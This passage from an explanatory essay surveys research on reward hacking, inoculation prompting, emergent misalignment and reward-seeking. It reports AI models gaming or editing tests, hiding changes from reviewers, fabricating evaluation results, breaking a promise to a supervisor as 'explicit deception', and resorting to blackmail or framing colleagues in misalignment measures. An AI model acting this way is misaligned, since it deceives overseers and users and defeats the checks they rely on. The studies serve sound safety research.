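People can label faults more easily when they planted them. Rachum and colleagues distinguish their "value-tuning bug", in which the treasure's value is cut from 10 to 1.5, from reward hacking, which "adds a perverse incentive". One of their hacking cases is a traffic-light controller that keeps switching its signals, which raises the number of vehicles counted per second while the queues grow. But a treasure worth only 1.5 also encourages the wrong behaviour. The researchers distinguish the two by whether they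 changed a number or added an incentive to create the fault, rather than by what change would repair it.

### Comparing two records

One class of faults can be identified without any interpretation. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) study errors in the data that passes between an environment and the program training the agent, which may run on different machines. They define a fault as a mismatch between what one side sent and what the other received. Each side records every step, and software compares the records.

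Gou and Lu planted faults such as outdated observations and rewards replaced by zeros. Comparing the records caught the fault in all 585 runs where they tried it, and raised no false alarms in 81 runs without a fault. A learning-curve test, which checked whether the agent's score had improved enough, caught at most one faulty run in ten when up to 10% of the values were wrong. When they replaced every reward in a pendulum task with zero, the logged score was 0, the best possible, while the agents' real scores were −1,196 or worse.

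In 12 runs with a hopping robot, the training program received one wrong observation as the robot fell. It never used that observation, so the trained agents were byte-for-byte identical to agents from runs without the fault. The two records still differed, which supports the earlier point that a difference the optimizer can't detect may still exist.

The method can't show whether the designer intended the reward, though. If the environment computes its reward with `distance <= 1`, both records will show the same number whether or not Anna meant to type that condition. Gou and Lu acknowledge that the comparison can't detect anything that goes wrong inside the environment. Their definition also depends on a choice about what the connection is for. They count rounded observations as a fault, but a team that rounded them on purpose to send less data would find the same difference and ignore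 it.

### A separate list for doubtful cases

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, and had to classify what the agents did. Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials for cheating, and the team checked by hand every finding it counted.

The reviewers counted something as an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing "the intended engineering work". One agent, for example, edited the code that collected its changes in order to hide some of them. The reviewers could use an agent's stated reasoning to support a finding but didn't require it, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal. Attempts counted even if the agent undid them or a safeguard blocked them. The audit therefore depends on both the task designers' purpose, which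 defines the intended work, and the agent's purpose, which the reviewers infer from its commands.

Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. They recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately from deliberate exploits. They also listed eleven borderline cases they hadn't counted, such as an agent measuring its progress with an edited copy of a checking program. A reader who disagrees can include these cases, raising the rate to at most 1.7%.

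Some of the attempts that Cole and colleagues counted are also debatable. One task asked for a program that could turn unfamiliar technical drawings into three-dimensional models, and in ten trials the agents' programs reused models from the public examples. Cole and colleagues call these the least clear-cut attempts. Excluding them lowers the overall rate only to 1.0%, but it changes which AI model has the most attempts, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon (11 in 208 trials) to Beam 1.0 (9, compared with Argon's 8).

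When in doubt, Herzig and colleagues kept the original label, while Thomas and colleagues put unresolved disagreements to a vote. Both methods give every case a label without showing which labels were doubtful. For reward faults, the regrown shields would fit better on a separate list of doubtful cases.

### Mistakes in contracts

Contract law distinguishes between a document that records an agreement wrongly and an agreement based on a false belief. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1981, covers both in sections 152 to 155. If two parties agree on one thing and mistakenly write down another, a court may correct the document, unless that would be unfair to outsiders who relied on it. If both parties were wrong about a basic assumption and the mistake seriously affected the exchange, the party it harmed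 can usually cancel the contract, unless that party bore the risk. Cancelling is harder when only one party was mistaken, and a bargain that merely turns out badly remains binding. Anna's typo resembles the wrongly written document, and Ben's belief about his cable resembles the false assumption. The comparison is imperfect because a contract has two parties and a court looks for what they agreed, whereas Ben can change his reward program without anyone's consent, unless other people have come to rely on it.

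Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract that doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. They think both are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible input-output pair. The regrown shields fit this comparison better than they fit either kind of mistake, because the designers may have made no provision for them. Courts and shared customs can help fill such gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the institutions and norms that surround an agreement.

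## Controlled experiments: models that can represent intent

The agent that played CoastRunners had no way to learn what its designers wanted. A language model may represent its designers' intent fairly well before reinforcement learning starts, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about games, coding tests and cheating. It also receives instructions during training, and developers often put standing instructions in a *system prompt* that comes before each task. The formal argument allowed for information about intent to reach the learner through a channel like this, and researchers have now tested what happens when it does.

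Suppose a language model steers the robot in the corridor, and the designer describes the task in the prompt. The reward program still contains `distance <= 1`, so stopping at cell 4 earns the most. If Clara's prompt is "stop beside the person in cell 5", training rewards the model for following its instructions. If Anna's prompt is "stop at the charger in cell 5", the same movements earn the same rewards, but training now rewards the model for ignoring its instructions and stopping short.

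The prompt can have this effect because it enters the training calculation separately from the reward. In a common method, the model writes several responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a task $x$ under a system prompt $s$. In its simplest form, the method then changes the model's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, x)$$

Here $A_i$ is the amount by which the reward for response $i$ exceeds the group's average, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, x)$ is the probability that the model gives that response. The reward program receives the response but not $s$. But the update changes the probability of the response *given* $s$, so the same reward for the same response can change the weights differently depending on $s$.

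### The same reward, different instructions

In *inoculation prompting*, developers train a model with prompts that request an unwanted behaviour, then use the model without those prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to write code that merely passes the tests, so that it picks up less of that habit.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave models information about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned these exploits also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example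 by cooperating with malicious people and committing sabotage. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

Anthropic's team then added a line to the system prompt saying that exploits were acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models kept exploiting the tests, but the broader misbehaviour did not follow. According to Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), Anthropic found more misalignment when the prompt presented the exploits as more misaligned. Jose could not reproduce this increase in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate fixed examples.

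Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and the system prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway. In the inoculated runs, the prompt also included a sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They trained five models under each condition and averaged each model's misalignment scores across ten measures. The measures included how often the model tried to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, with blackmail as an available means, and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct.

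Without the extra sentence, models that learned to exploit the tests did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as they exploited the tests more often. Inoculated models also learned to exploit the tests, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to.

These runs use the same reward program, but the models receive different rewards over the course of training because the prompt also affects which responses they try. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a model learned to exploit tests soonest when the prompt asked it to. So some of the difference between inoculated and ordinary models could come from what they practised and when.

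Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem, since every model sees the same answers. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. The prompt had accounted for the Spanish but not the capitals, so only the capitals became a general habit.

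They suggest this happens because an example puts less pressure on a model to change if the prompt has already made that example unsurprising. If a model chooses between two answers, and picks the one in the training example with probability $p$, the example pushes up the log-odds of that answer in proportion to $1-p$. If the prompt raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the push becomes about ten times smaller.

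### Stated intent or a mere label

Inoculation might depend less on intent than on the model tying the bad behaviour to a particular prompt and stopping when that prompt is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole at rates near 100% with the training prompt and almost never without it. Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) shows that this dependence on the prompt can suppress good habits too. Rewording the inoculation prompt during training made the good habits carry over better, but the unwanted ones also came back.

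The suppressed behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the one from training, as Dubiński and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The resemblance can be in the model's internal activity rather than the wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared this activity under different prompts with the activity under the inoculation prompt. Prompts that produced more similar activity tended to bring the behaviour back more strongly, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts did.

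*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe training material with an invented word and later put that word into system prompts. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they negated the inoculation. If the model had interpreted the prompt as a statement about what its developers wanted, the negation should have changed its behavior.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared inoculation prompts with placebo prompts that did not request the bad behaviour. The inoculation prompts protected better, and strong ones cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which a simple link between prompt and behaviour wouldn't explain. The prompt's content therefore seems to matter, though models don't always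 read it as a person would.

The effect also varies between models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained a 7-billion-parameter model under six prompts, ranging from one that forbade exploits to one that requested them. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six, and misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two measures. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and their models had shown little emergent misalignment to begin with. They suggest that weaker public models may not associate exploits with wrongdoing as strongly as Anthropic's Claude does. If so, permission to exploit the tests would have little effect on them.

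A model's stated views about intent can be a poor guide to what it will learn. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploits as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers were favorable to exploits, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own. Yet after reinforcement learning it was *more* misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary runs between 0.25 and 0.36. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, which gives a p-value of 0.008.

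The same technique worked when the documents linked exploits with a particular style of ethical reasoning, a connection the model didn't already have. So in this one model, with this amount of text, documents could create a new association but not undo the old one between exploits and bad behaviour.

### Training rewards and stated tasks

People use "reward hacking" for two things, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls *misspecified-reward exploitation* and *task gaming*. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that developers would have preferred their reward function not to reward. The name uses "misspecified" broadly, to include bugs. In task gaming, someone later gives a model a task in a prompt and the model cheats, perhaps by changing the tests it has to pass.

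The developer's intent determines whether training exploited a faulty reward, while the user's intent determines whether a model gamed a task. If a hospital asks a model for a program, and the model passes the hospital's careless test without writing a useful program, it has gamed the hospital's task. The test may contain a bug, but it didn't train the model, so finding that bug wouldn't show that the developer's reward program had one.

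Exploiting the training reward and gaming a task can each occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter people because human raters liked it has exploited its training reward without cheating on any stated task. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites experiments in which models learned task gaming even though the outcome labels in training were perfect, and others in which they learned it from documents about reward hacking. The two often occur together, as in Anthropic's experiment, where cheating on the coding tests earned training reward.

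The distinction starts to blur for a *reward-seeker*, a model that works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. Such a model treats getting a high training reward as its task, so it can game that task too. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reports no known example of a reward-seeker, but later work has measured something close to one.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

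If a grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that aims to do what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by teaching models that the grader rewarded the opposite of what another party wanted.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy might read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the other copy would read the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks. Let $f$ be a feature such as single quotation marks, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. The method compares how often each copy produces $f$:

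$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

In the first term the grader prefers $f$ and the other party doesn't, and in the second their preferences are swapped. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference. Any general tendency to use single quotation marks affects both terms and tends to cancel. The opposition matters because a helpful model that is told only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users share it.

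Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents described conflicts among these other parties instead, the results changed much less during training. So the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

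Quotation marks are harmless, so the experiments also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish. The figures show how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
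| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87% condition. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly keep its word, even though leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. In one transcript, which the team chose as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership considered a broken commitment a failure, but reasoned that the grader would run the tests. It then broke the promise, describing its plan as "explicit deception".

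A model can therefore represent the difference between what its developers want and what its grader rewards, and still pursue the reward. If a reward-seeking model steered Anna's robot, telling it that `<=` was a typo might not change its behavior. It would still have a reason to stop at cell 4 as long as it expected the program to give reward there.

Training on exploits strengthened this tendency. On short coding tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, a public OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15.

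The evidence on o3 comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The method also relies on invented documents, and Jose and Stastny found that these could leave only shallow beliefs. This matters less here because Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after the documents, with no further reinforcement learning that could weaken the beliefs.

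### Whether models recognise an exploit

Another way to test whether a model can tell an exploit from the intended solution is to ask it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did this with o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program but planned to return an answer that the scoring system had already worked out. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when the researchers asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what users wanted.

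Recognition didn't prevent the behaviour. METR tested added instructions on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

These were cases of task gaming. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, and takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned during training to cheat for reward. That is plausible, but task gaming can have other causes, and METR had no access to the training reward.

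A model that admits to an exploit when questioned may not have thought of it as an exploit at the time, so reasoning written before the act is better evidence. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games and a set of files, some containing planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution. Software recorded whenever a model used one. Across 12 models, this happened in an average of 17.2% of trials. The researchers report reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate approaches before cheating.

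Roth and colleagues also argue that cheating was deliberate because a model that cheated once almost always did so again. This is weaker evidence, since a model that believed the shortcut was allowed would repeat it too. The prompt in the main benchmark told models to follow the rules of the game but didn't say whether they could read other files. They accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a faulty rule by accident. In a separate experiment with five models, explicitly forbidding cheating reduced but didn't eliminate it.

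Some of the planted opportunities were "logical bugs", such as a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that accepted illegal moves. The researchers added these bugs deliberately, so the code was correct for their benchmark and wrong only by the ordinary rules of the puzzle, which a language model can learn from its training text. A model that detected such a fault was comparing the program with a public convention, and didn't need information about what its programmer intended.

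A model's reasoning doesn't always show that it regards its shortcut as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with tools and found that 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One model invented the results of an evaluation it hadn't run and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The model may have sincerely misread the task or been making an excuse, and its words alone don't show which.

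### Reporting a defect instead of exploiting it

A model that can recognise a faulty test could report it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine coding problems with defective checkers. Some checkers rejected valid solutions, and others used test data that was incorrect or broke the problem's rules. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, giving 360 runs per condition. She counted a run as reward hacking if the model supplied a ready-made answer instead of computing one, or changed the tests.

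| What the model had | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 23.6% | – |
| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| A written policy against reward hacking | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The models filed 154 reports. Of these, 153 correctly identified the defect, and only two came from runs that also included reward hacking. With both additions, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking altogether, while the proportion of problems solved barely changed. The two that continued were Google Gemini models.

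The models often noticed the defects without mentioning them in their submitted answers. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but did so in their submitted answers in only 213. These totals include a further condition with a one-sentence warning.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reporting tool itself, because the prompt that introduced it also told models that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that this mixes a new option with advice about which option to choose. The result also comes from only nine problems and from models she selected because they exploited tests fairly often.

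To file a correct report, a model had to compare the checker with the problem statement, which served as a separate specification. A model could catch Anna's typo with this kind of comparison, but not Ben's mistake about the cable.

The experiment also shows the difference between breaking a rule and failing to achieve an aim. Of the 193 runs in the table that count as reward hacking, 70 changed a test file but also submitted a correct solution. Those 70 runs could satisfy someone who only wanted a working program, but not someone who needed the tests left alone.

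### What survives of the formal argument

The equations in the formal argument still hold if the environment $E$ includes everything the model reads during training and the algorithm $A$ includes the model's starting weights. A prompt can then affect the trained model, but the designer's intent affects it only through what the designer writes. A designer who writes that exploits are acceptable and means it will get the same distribution of models as one who writes the same sentence as a precaution. Jose and Stastny's ordinary and inoculated runs had the same purpose, to study models that exploit tests, and differed only in wording.

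The reward signal still carries no information about intent beyond what the reward program contains. But two teams with the same reward program and tasks may no longer get similar agents. A reward for passing a broken test can teach one model a narrow trick and another a broader disregard for what people want, depending partly on how the prompt describes the trick.

None of these experiments compares a bug with a misspecification. The inoculation studies compare behaviour that the prompt permits with behaviour that it leaves unexplained or forbids, and a typo or a bad decision can reward either kind. For a language model in the corridor, the outcome might depend on whether the designer put the rule or the aim in the prompt. If Ben wrote his rule, "stop in cell 4 or cell 5", his model would be following instructions, as Clara's would. If he wrote his aim, "stop where you can charge", his model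 would be rewarded for failing to achieve that aim, as Anna's would, provided it could tell that the cable was too short.
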